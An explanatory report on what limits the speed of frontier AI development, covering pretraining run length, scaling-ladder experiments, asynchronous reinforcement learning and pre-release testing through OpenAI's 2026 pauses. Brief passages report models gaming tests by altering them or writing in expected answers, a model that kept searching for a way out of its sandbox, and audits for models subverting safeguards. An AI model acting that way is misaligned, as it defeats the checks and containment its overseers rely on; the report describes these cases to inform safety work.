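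The three factors multiply to give growth of about 3.6-fold a year. If runs stayed the same length, growth would be 2.4-fold. A developer would then have to increase the number of chips 2.6-fold each year, instead of 1.69-fold, to keep up the old pace.

That would be difficult for all the leading companies to do at once. The computing power of a single run's chips would have to grow 3.6-fold a year, while the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leading companies would need a rising share of the world's new chips, or would have to put a larger share of their own into one run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between the decision to build a cluster and its completion. Epoch AI applies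 this mainly to a company's total stock of chips, and thinks single training runs could still keep growing quickly for some time.

An end to the trend toward longer runs would benefit the development cycle. If run length kept growing 1.4-fold a year from three months in 2024, pretraining would take more than five months longer by 2027, and all of that extra time would be on the critical path.

### Faster progress makes shorter runs better

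Since the best length is 1/g, it falls as progress speeds up. If AI systems tripled the pace of algorithmic research, three years of improvement would arrive in one, and methods would improve 27-fold a year instead of threefold. With chips improving as before, the best length would be 1 / (0.300 + 3.296) = 0.278 years, or 3.3 months instead of 8.6. A developer who kept to the old schedule would finish with a recipe more than eight months old, and methods would have improved at least ninefold in that time. Under this formula, the best length approaches zero as g grows without limit, a possibility that matters for theories of self-improving AI.

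A developer needs 2.6 times as many chips to do the same arithmetic in 3.3 months instead of 8.6. With the same chips, it can do only 39 per cent of the arithmetic in the shorter run. If it keeps the ratio of data to parameters constant, the model has about 38 per cent fewer parameters and is trained on 38 per cent less data. Better methods can more than make up for this, since they would have improved by a factor of more than four in the 5.3 months that the developer waited before starting. The technical limits would still allow a developer with enough chips to go faster, as the shortest efficient duration for a run of 10^27 FLOP is around 20 days.

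## Why experiments come in sequence

Before a pretraining run can start, the developer has to decide what to train. It can't afford to train every candidate design at full size at the same time and keep the best one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only 9.6 per cent, or roughly $500 million, paid for the final runs of released models. The whole $5 billion would have paid for about ten full-size versions of each model, enough to try every combination of three yes-or-no choices but not four.

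The other 90 per cent covers experiments, but also synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Two smaller Chinese companies disclosed comparable spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu put the share of final runs at 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, though MiniMax's figure drops to about 12 per cent without its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. All these figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because chips stand idle more often during experiments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but Epoch's estimate of how OpenAI divides its R&D compute dates from 2024.

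### Climbing a scaling ladder

Developers test most ideas on small models and move only the promising ones up to larger sizes. This series of increasingly large runs is called a scaling ladder. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Ling 2.0 models from the Chinese group Inclusion AI, describes one in detail. The largest Ling 2.0 model, Ling-1T, has a trillion parameters, of which 51 billion are active for any one token.

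The Ling team began with nearly a thousand small runs to find good values for the learning rate and batch size. The largest of these runs used 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Ling-1T's pretraining took an estimated 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 20,000 times as much.

The next step was to fit scaling laws, formulas that describe how a quantity changes with compute. The most common one describes the loss:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

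C is the training compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and the exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. The Ling team fitted similar power laws for the best learning rate, the best batch size and the best balance between model size and data. It also derived a law for the architecture from more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters.

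These laws let the team test new ideas in what it calls a wind tunnel, a standard set of five models with 500 million to 8 billion parameters. The laws determine the settings for all five, so the team could predict the final loss to within 0.01 and compare a new feature with the baseline at every size. The five runs together took 35 per cent as much compute as the team's older method, a single test on a 16-billion-parameter model. The team then extrapolated the results a hundredfold to Ling-1T.

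The settings also have to carry over to the large model, because searching for them at full size is often prohibitively expensive, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains. The Ling team calculated them from its fitted laws, which gave Ling-1T a learning rate a little over half that of the 16-billion-parameter model. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) analyses another method, which builds the adjustment into the model by setting the learning rate to η × n^(−a), where n is the width of the network and a is derived from theory. Developers tune η on a small model and use the same value for the large one.

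Both methods can work well. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), settings predicted from runs with at most a sixteenth of the target's compute budget clearly beat the usual rules of thumb. But existing rules may not fit a new kind of model. *Scaling Categorical Flow Maps* (2026) tuned a new type of language model at 400 million parameters and found that the standard transfer rules did worse than no transfer. The model had layers that the theory behind those rules did not cover.

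Before the full run, a developer can test the complete recipe once more near full scale, for instance with a tenth of the final compute. This can reveal instabilities that smaller models do not have. Epoch AI notes that experiments that prepare for a final run are often called "derisking runs".

Many of the runs on a ladder can be done in parallel. The Ling team's thousand small runs did not depend on each other's results, and neither did the five runs in a wind-tunnel test. But the team needed settings from the fitted laws before it could start the wind-tunnel test, and had to finish that test before designing Ling-1T.

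Suppose a hypothetical developer's final run takes 90 days on all of its chips. If smaller runs used the same chips equally efficiently, a trial with a thousandth of the compute would take about two hours, one with a hundredth 22 hours, and one with a tenth nine days. Testing a single idea at all three sizes could take ten days. But if the developer tests 1,000 ideas at the smallest size, the best 100 at the next and the best ten at the largest, each stage takes 90 days, for a total of 270. With ten times as many chips, the total might fall to 27 days, but the three stages would still come one after another.

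### How well small runs predict large ones

If small runs predicted large ones perfectly, developers could skip the medium-sized runs. In the best-known success, OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute, but that prediction covered only one training recipe. To choose between two recipes, a developer has to predict the difference in their results, which may be smaller than the error in predicting either one.

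Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that small runs deserve a better reputation. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. They found no scaling law when they tried four combinations of settings per size, and could not fit one reliably with 16. With 64 they got a rough law, and with 256 an accurate one. Small models are more sensitive to their settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

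That much tuning is practical because compute grows with the square of model size if training data grows in proportion. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues used their method to work out where in each layer to place the step that rescales the numbers passing through it, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They reached the answer that developers now accept, using as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

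Even so, their fits became unreliable beyond about a tenfold extrapolation. Independent fits agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mostly because each gave a different value for E. When each design in the layer comparison was fitted with its own E, the losing design appeared to win at very large sizes. The method also works only for comparisons on the same training data. Models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, but this does not hold when the data changes. Earlier work by Lourie found that as few as 39 per cent of tasks improve predictably with scale. Small runs are therefore less useful for comparing data mixes.

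Better scaling laws could reduce the compute needed for the smaller training runs. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that matches the accuracy of the most widely used law with up to ten times less compute for the fitting runs. Developers would still need to check the result at larger sizes.

More seriously, some of the most valuable improvements look modest in small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed one improvement at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together cut it by less than a factor of ten, and other improvements taken from published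 studies added less than another factor of ten.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs, the older architecture that Transformers replaced. The reducible part of the loss (the part above E) fell with an exponent of 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. To reach a fairly poor loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the team uses as the level of notable models in 2023, the figures are:

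| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| More training data relative to model size | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every size | 2.6-fold |
| All together | 3,360-fold |

The first two gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88 per cent of the total, measured logarithmically. The second corrected a mistake that came partly from small experiments. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded from fairly small models that model size should grow much faster than data, and for about two years developers trained large models on too little data.

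The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. The extrapolation covers roughly a hundred-thousandfold increase in compute, so a 25 per cent change in the difference between the two exponents, up or down, would put the total gain between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, even with the curves held to the losses the team measured at 10^16 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also tried only eight learning rates per size and left most other settings alone, far less tuning than Lourie and colleagues found necessary for models this small. The Transformer exponent that Gundlach and colleagues found matches other studies, but little published work exists to check their LSTM exponent against, and better tuning might narrow the gap between the two.

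Testing on a ladder of several model sizes can reveal some gains that grow with scale. The Transformer's growing advantage was already measurable below 30 million parameters, and the Ling team used the same approach to find that the advantage of models with many experts over ordinary ones grows with compute. A test at a single small size would have missed both trends. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. A developer would miss any such methods if it dropped every idea that failed at the smallest size.

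In one study, multiplying the separate gains of the changes tested predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Because separate gains don't reliably predict the combined gain, a team that tests 20 changes in parallel still has to test the successful ones together in a further round.

### How many rounds are enough

Economists asked how far research can run in parallel long before language models existed. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells an example that the economist Richard Nelson published in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With a probability of 40 per cent it turns out to be a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. The expected cost of a single prototype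 and its completion is

10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million

and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes at once, the chance that at least one is good rises to 64 per cent. The expected cost falls to $88 million and the time to 50.8 months, so the second prototype more than pays for itself.

Scherer added an option that Nelson had left out. The air force could build up to three prototypes one at a time, starting the next only if the last is poor. This costs only $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. Working in sequence saves money because an early success makes the later prototypes unnecessary, while working in parallel saves time.

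Scherer then asked how many rounds to plan when success is rare. In one of his cases, each trial costs $1,000, lasts a year and succeeds with a probability of 1 per cent, and a success earns $25,000 a year. These are the most profitable plans for different numbers of rounds:

| Rounds planned | Trials per round | Chance of success | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 years |
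| 2 | 87 | 83% | 1.42 years |
| 3 | 74 | 89% | 1.70 years |
| 4 | 66 | 93% | 1.92 years |

Two rounds bring much more profit than one, but a third and fourth add little. Scherer assumes here that a failed trial teaches nothing about the next one. His earlier work found that learning from each trial strengthens the case for working in sequence, while learning between simultaneous projects strengthens the case for working in parallel.

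In a bandit problem, a mathematical model of learning, a gambler divides T pulls among K slot machines with unknown average payouts. Regret is the amount the gambler loses compared with always playing the best machine. In the batched version, the gambler must commit to each batch of pulls before seeing any of its results. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) analyses the case of two machines and compares it to clinical trials, in which doctors treat patients in a few large groups.

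A few batches are enough because the gambler can narrow the choice quickly. The first batch tries every machine equally. The gambler then drops the clearly bad ones and compares the rest in a larger batch. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) proves that, for T pulls, a number of batches proportional to log log T keeps the worst-case regret close to the best possible, even for a gambler who sees each result immediately. For a million pulls, log log T is less than 3. A stricter standard also requires the gambler to lose little on easy sets of machines, where a fully sequential gambler would lose almost nothing. Under that standard, *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a guarantee weaker than the sequential one by a factor of T^(1/B) for B batches. For a million pulls, the factor is 1,000 with two batches, 10 with six and under 3 with 14.

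Some AI experiments need only one round or a few. Lourie and colleagues drew 256 combinations of settings at random from a range they had chosen beforehand, so all 256 could run at once. Choosing among 50 existing data sets could take two or three rounds.

The result does not apply to experiments that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers may notice an instability in one run, work out its cause and invent a fix that they had not planned to test. It is as if some slot machines stayed hidden until the gambler had played the machine in front. If the best machine is behind a line of nine others, the gambler needs ten rounds to play it, however many machines they can play at once.

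### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. It provides an unusually complete history of how improvements follow one another. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

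Some records depended on earlier ones. Record 11 added skip connections, which pass information directly from early layers to later ones, and record 32 improved the way the model controls them. The program also limits how extreme the model's output scores can get. Record 18 lowered that limit from 30 to 15, and record 60 merged the limiting step and the loss calculation into one faster operation. Nobody could have proposed records 32 and 60 in that form before the program had the features they improve.

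Other records depended on work outside the contest. Record 12 cut the time considerably by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released software tool. Record 62 combined an idea from 2017 with a recent one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Many of the early gains could have come in any order. Most of the first 20 records imported or adapted published techniques, and METR counts only one invention among them, the Muon optimizer. A team with enough chips could have tested most of these techniques in parallel and then combined the best in a few rounds. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time had fallen to about three minutes by January 2025, a fifteenfold improvement. A third of the later records were inventions, and all the later records together only halved the time.

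Prime Intellect, an American AI company, saw a similar division when it let AI agents work on the contest by themselves for about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but they had trouble coming up with new ideas and needed new records from human contestants to keep improving.

The order of the records exaggerates how much they depended on one another. Every new record has to beat the last one, so contestants normally start from the latest program even if their change has nothing to do with the previous one. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), a test in which AI agents try to reproduce 19 of the improvements, also gives the agent the previous record's program each time. The history leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how many experiments each success required. Some tricks that help a model with 124 million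 parameters won't help a large one, although developers have since used Muon to train much larger models.

The records were spread over 22 months because people needed time to think of ideas, write the code and try things that did not work. Waiting for runs to finish was not the cause, since even at 45 minutes each, 77 runs would take less than 58 hours. Runs at the frontier take much longer. If ten improvements each build on the one before, and each needs a nine-day trial near full scale, the trials alone take 90 days, as long as the final run in the earlier example.

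## Reinforcement learning on long tasks

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to carry out tasks. The delay at this stage depends heavily on how long those tasks take.

In each step of training, the current model attempts a batch of tasks, such as fixing software bugs. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A scoring system, often a set of automated tests, gives every rollout a reward. The optimizer then changes the weights to make whatever the model did in high-scoring rollouts more likely, and the updated model attempts the next batch. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model attempts each task several times, and a rollout counts as high-scoring if its reward is above the average for that set of attempts.

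The rollouts in a batch do not depend on one another, so a developer with enough chips can run thousands at once. Within a rollout, very little can happen in parallel, because a language model generates text one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. If the model also runs programs or searches the web, it has to wait for each result before it can continue.

In synchronous training, an update cannot start until the last rollout of the batch has finished. On a coding task in *Heddle* (2026), the slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median one. For a model with 30 billion parameters in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the median training step took 889 seconds, 770 of them spent generating rollouts. The average rollout was about 3,700 tokens long, but a few that ran to the 16,384-token limit took up most of the time. Adding chips to existing training systems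 brings only a limited speed-up, according to *Part II* (2025), a paper on a system called ROLL Flash.

### The 417-day example

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a rollout takes 10 hours and that training needs 1,000 successive updates. Then

run time = updates × rollout time = 1,000 × 10 hours = 10,000 hours

or 417 days. More chips can add rollouts to each batch, but they cannot finish a 10-hour rollout any sooner. Larger batches may reduce the number of updates, though only up to a point, as in pretraining.

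A thousand updates is realistic. The coding experiment in *Li²SAO* (2026) used 200, and the longest run in Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used 7,400. Ten hours is much longer than most current rollouts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a 501-billion-parameter open model from the AI company Reflection, gives a median rollout time of about 12 minutes, and only about 2 per cent of rollouts took more than an hour. But in roughly one update out of five, at least one rollout took over six hours. At that rate, a synchronous run of 1,000 updates would include 200 of these slow updates, which alone would take at least 50 days.

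Rollouts will probably get longer as developers train models for longer tasks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* connects this trend to METR's finding that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human would need, doubled every seven months. METR's January 2026 estimate puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A model may work much faster than a person, so these task lengths are not rollout lengths. If rollouts did lengthen at these rates, Beam's median of 12 minutes would reach 10 hours in a little over three years at the slower rate, or in under a year and a half at the faster one. Tests of AI systems already include tasks this long. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gives models 2 to 12 hours for each of 36 research and engineering tasks.

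However, developers may not have to train models on ten-hour tasks to get models that can do them. *h1* (2025) joined short problems, such as school mathematics questions, into long chains in which each step depends on earlier ones. Training on gradually longer chains also improved long reasoning on problems unlike those in training. These chains are still far simpler than a day of programming.

### Training on outdated attempts

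Developers can avoid much of the waiting with asynchronous reinforcement learning. One group of chips generates rollouts continuously while another updates the weights, using whatever rollouts have finished. Some of these began several updates ago. The number of updates between the weights that produced a rollout and the current ones is the rollout's staleness, and developers usually limit it. With a limit of K, up to K other updates can take place while a rollout is running, so the minimum becomes

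run time = updates × rollout time / (K + 1)

For the illustrative run, that gives:

| Staleness limit (K) | Shortest run |
|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 417 days |
| 1 | 208 days |
| 5 | 69 days |
| 8 | 46 days |

Extra chips are useful again, because K + 1 batches of rollouts are in progress at once. The 46-day run needs about nine times as many chips for generation as the synchronous run, and adding more than that would save no further time.

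Reflection loosened the limit further. It sent new weights to the generating chips after every update, and unfinished rollouts continued with them, so only the beginning of a long rollout came from the oldest weights. On average, tokens were five updates old when the trainer used them. Reflection also discarded rollouts that missed a deadline.

Two studies suggest that training can tolerate some staleness. In tests on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model, Khatri and colleagues got the best results with a limit of eight updates. They also found that passing new weights to unfinished rollouts gave about the same final performance as an older asynchronous method, with much less computing. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) reports no loss of performance with a limit of five. In that set-up, the main process stopped once 95 per cent of the tasks were complete,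 and a separate process finished the rest for use in a later update.

*Relax* (2026) cites a speed-up of up to 2.77 times for AReaL, a fully asynchronous system for training reasoning models. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 38.0 per cent on five mathematics tests after asynchronous training, compared with 36.3 per cent after synchronous GRPO with twice as many rollouts. The learning method also differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of asynchrony.

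Asynchronous training can fail without precautions. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model asynchronously, and standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates. To prevent this, they ignored tokens whose probability had changed too much since the model generated them. They also stopped using groups of rollouts, because finished rollouts become outdated while the slowest one in the group is still running. They compared each attempt with a second model's estimate of how well it was likely to go, instead of with the group average. With these changes, training stayed stable for about 1,000 updates. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 23.0 to 29.8 per cent, while GRPO with only the first fix reached 27.0 per cent. Developers then used the method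 to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

Staleness can also force developers to take smaller steps. In tests on Llama models, *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that training becomes unstable when staleness times learning rate exceeds a roughly constant value. A developer at that limit who doubles the staleness has to halve the learning rate. If the run then needs twice as many updates, the developer gains almost nothing. Runs with low learning rates also take longer to collapse, so a short trial may not reveal that a long run will fail.

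A less visible problem is that the model may learn less from hard tasks. *WAR* (2026) points out that short rollouts finish first and are overrepresented in early batches. Discarding the stalest rollouts can make this worse, because *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) finds that harder problems tend to need longer rollouts. Deadlines probably have the same effect.

In late 2025, *Seer* (2025) and *RollPacker* (2025) reported that many practitioners still preferred synchronous training because it gave better or more reliable results. Judging by Beam and GLM-5.2, at least some developers of large models now think the time saved by asynchronous training is worth the risk for long tasks.

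### Shortening the attempts

Another approach is to cut long rollouts into parts. *AgentMath* (2025) trains models to solve mathematics problems using software tools. Each rollout pauses when it reaches a limit on tokens or tool calls, then resumes in a later round. This made training 2.2 to 2.5 times faster, because no single rollout could hold up a whole batch. But a 10-hour rollout still takes 10 hours, and its early parts come from older weights. *RollVerify* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks and repairs such rollouts before training on them. On mathematics tasks, this gave about the same accuracy as training only on fresh rollouts, at a lower cost.

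RollPacker keeps rollouts fresh by postponing the long ones and running them together in separate rounds. Most rounds are then short, but each long round still can't finish until its slowest rollout does.

Rewards for intermediate steps could reduce the number of updates a run needs. A verdict of success or failure at the end of a rollout carries at most one bit of information, regardless of the rollout's length. The Oxford analysis puts the information gained from the longest reasoning chains at less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Rewarding useful intermediate steps would provide more information and let developers update the weights before a task is complete, but the model might learn to collect partial rewards without finishing the task. Reflection had trouble even with final rewards, because a model can pass tests by altering them or by writing the expected answers into the program.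 The company used a second model to check the successful attempts, and revised that model's instructions as new tricks appeared. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* argues that intermediate rewards may not be necessary, since algorithms can learn from a final result which of millions of tokens contributed to it.

Faster token generation shortens every rollout. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which speeds up the slowest rollouts without using outdated weights. *Seer* notes that this is harder in reinforcement learning, because the large model keeps changing and the small model's guesses get worse. Faster generation does not reduce the time spent on tools. If four hours of a ten-hour rollout go on compiling and testing software, the rollout would still take four hours even if text generation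 were instant.

Simulated environments can shorten those waits by replacing a slow website, laboratory or training run with a fast imitation. Developers have to work to make them accurate, because the model will also learn to exploit their faults. Reflection's practice tasks for software don't imitate slow processes, but they show how much checking this work can involve. Reflection started with several million tasks of all kinds and kept nearly one million. Its engineers found some faults only when they examined attempts from a round of training, so they had to improve the tasks over several rounds.

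Developers can also divide the training. Reflection trained one copy of Beam on long tasks and another on alignment and general behaviour, then trained a single model to imitate both. The merged model scored higher than the long-task specialist on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test (67.1 against 62.2 per cent), but lower on another, DeepSWE (40.2 against 43.4 per cent).

### What scaling studies found

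Khatri and colleagues asked whether the early part of a reinforcement-learning run can predict the rest. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and fitted the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after an amount of compute C. R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling that R approaches as compute increases, and Cmid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain from R₀ to A. B sets how quickly R approaches A beyond Cmid. Their recommended recipe has a B of about 2, so doubling the compute from Cmid raises the total gain to 80 per cent of what is possible, and doubling it again raises it to 94 per cent.

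In Khatri and colleagues' largest experiment, a fit to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that extrapolating to twice the compute was reliable in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. The Ling team extrapolated much further in pretraining, to a hundred times the compute. Khatri and colleagues could predict a run only after completing a large part of it, so testing a new recipe this way may take nearly half as long as using it.

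Stopping the test earlier can lead to the wrong choice. Larger batches and longer outputs slowed progress at first but raised the level at which performance plateaued, and some methods that looked better with little compute fell behind later. For long tasks, the settings that eventually perform best may therefore also be the slowest to test.

Adding compute to reinforcement learning may also bring ever smaller gains. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared OpenAI's reasoning models and found that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. He expects most future gains from this kind of training to depend on models reasoning for longer, which would also make rollouts longer.

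### Shorter or longer development cycles?

Reinforcement learning used to be a small part of training. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 chip-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute, but they also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3. According to an Epoch AI analysis reported in The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, the reasoning phase of training typically used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP in 2025, compared with over 10^26 for the whole of Grok 3's training.

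By a rough estimate, Beam's reinforcement learning may have used up to three times as many chip-hours as its pretraining. The reinforcement learning lasted four weeks on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips, or at most seven million chip-hours. At peak capacity, over 80 per cent of the chips generated rollouts and the rest updated the weights. By the same rule of thumb as for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, Beam's pretraining took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take around two million chip-hours at the pace of Microsoft's run on similar chips.

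Reinforcement learning can shorten a development cycle when it replaces a new pretraining run, as with Olmo 3.1 Think. It may also be easier than pretraining to spread over several sites. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that chips that generate rollouts need new weights only occasionally. Developers can therefore use computing capacity that would be hard to combine for pretraining.

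Reinforcement learning adds time to the critical path of a new base model. Olmo 3's post-training took 9 days and Beam's reinforcement learning took 28, and longer tasks would extend this unless the remedies offset the added time. These figures don't show whether cycles have become shorter or longer overall, because the two models differ greatly in size and purpose, and Beam is Reflection's first open model, so it has no predecessor to compare its schedule with.

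## Testing before release

After reinforcement learning, a developer must test what the new model can do and whether it is safe to release, which can take months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. That gap was more than twice as long as the 95-day training run, although OpenAI also spent part of it improving the model. More chips and more testers can shorten some of this work.

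### What testers can do at the same time

Test questions do not depend on one another, so a developer can run them all at once. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the model needs two minutes for each. Answering them in sequence would take two weeks, but with enough chips the whole test takes two minutes. If the developer adds one task that takes the model 16 hours, the test takes 16 hours, and extra chips can't shorten it.

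More chips also help developers find rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in one attempt out of a hundred, a developer needs 299 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 0.95), and all 299 can run at the same time. But if the misbehaviour starts only after the model has worked for a week, no number of parallel attempts will reveal it in a day.

Red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, can work in parallel and start before training ends. From early August to mid-September 2024, OpenAI gave outside red teams access to snapshots of an o1 model at different stages of its training. OpenAI also lets the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test unreleased prototypes of its safeguards continuously instead of before each launch. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' policies typically schedule tests during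 training as well as before and after release. Early tests leave more time for repairs, but further training can change a model's behaviour, so testers have to repeat at least the important tests on the final version.

Repairs have to happen in sequence. Testers find a fault, engineers retrain the model, and testers check the new version. In a hypothetical case where finding a fault takes four days, retraining takes five and checking takes one, three rounds take 30 days. Doubling the number of red teams might reduce the time to find each fault to two days, but the three rounds would still take 24. Testers also have to recheck old faults, because a repair can bring one back. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested it against the successful attacks from earlier rounds and began a new wave of attacks.

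Some problems appear only when a model is in use. OpenAI describes a model that could pursue a goal through repeated attempts over a long period. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed-off environment in which they ran programs, but this one often kept looking for a way out, in one case during an internal test on the NanoGPT speedrun. OpenAI responds to such problems by learning from limited use before giving more people access. This takes calendar time but doesn't have to delay the first release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026, for example, OpenAI released a model for finding security flaws to a small group of vetted customers and planned to admit others over the following weeks.

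Outside evaluations may take months. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months, the blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will check, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use, and evidence of that builds up only as staff use the models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. If every release had to wait for a four-month assessment, testing would take longer than most known pretraining runs. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it signed, without waiting for these assessments.

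### Why longer tasks are harder to test

As models work for longer on their own, realistic test attempts take longer, as do rollouts in training. Testers also need tasks long enough to show where a model fails, and METR's measurements of time horizons show how quickly testers run out of them.

A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise and tested models on the same tasks. Each model attempted each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a curve of the form

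P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which P is one half), and b sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. To estimate h, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. If the model completes almost every task, a much larger h fits the results nearly as well as the estimated one.

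In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228. The number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which is still only about one task in seven. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that time-horizon values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The human times are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in them could lower the 50 per cent horizons of frontier models by about 30 per cent, but it could not rule out no reduction or one as large as 60 per cent. An estimate of 16 hours would then fall to about 11, with a range from 6 to 16. Software horizons are also a poor guide to other work, since METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use.

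Timing people takes longer than running these tests, because all 1,800 or so attempts can run at once, while a task that takes an expert a month takes at least a month to time. METR can time people before a new model exists, which keeps this work off the critical path if it starts early enough. If horizons kept doubling every 89 days, tasks four times as long would extend the collection's useful life by only about six months.

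OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI was concerned that the training data might have included material from the test. It built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Developers cannot prepare a test like that far in advance, because the flaws have to be new.

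### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's work on the Astra models in 2026 gives an unusually detailed record of how safety work can delay training as well as release.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July–August | Paused reinforcement learning on upcoming models for two weeks after a security incident |
| 7 August | Warned that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities |
| 28 August | Restarted a large reinforcement-learning run |
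| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |
| 20 September | Began a second pause after another incident |
| 28 September | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed training its most capable models |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the July break-in at Hugging Face by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which workloads could resume.

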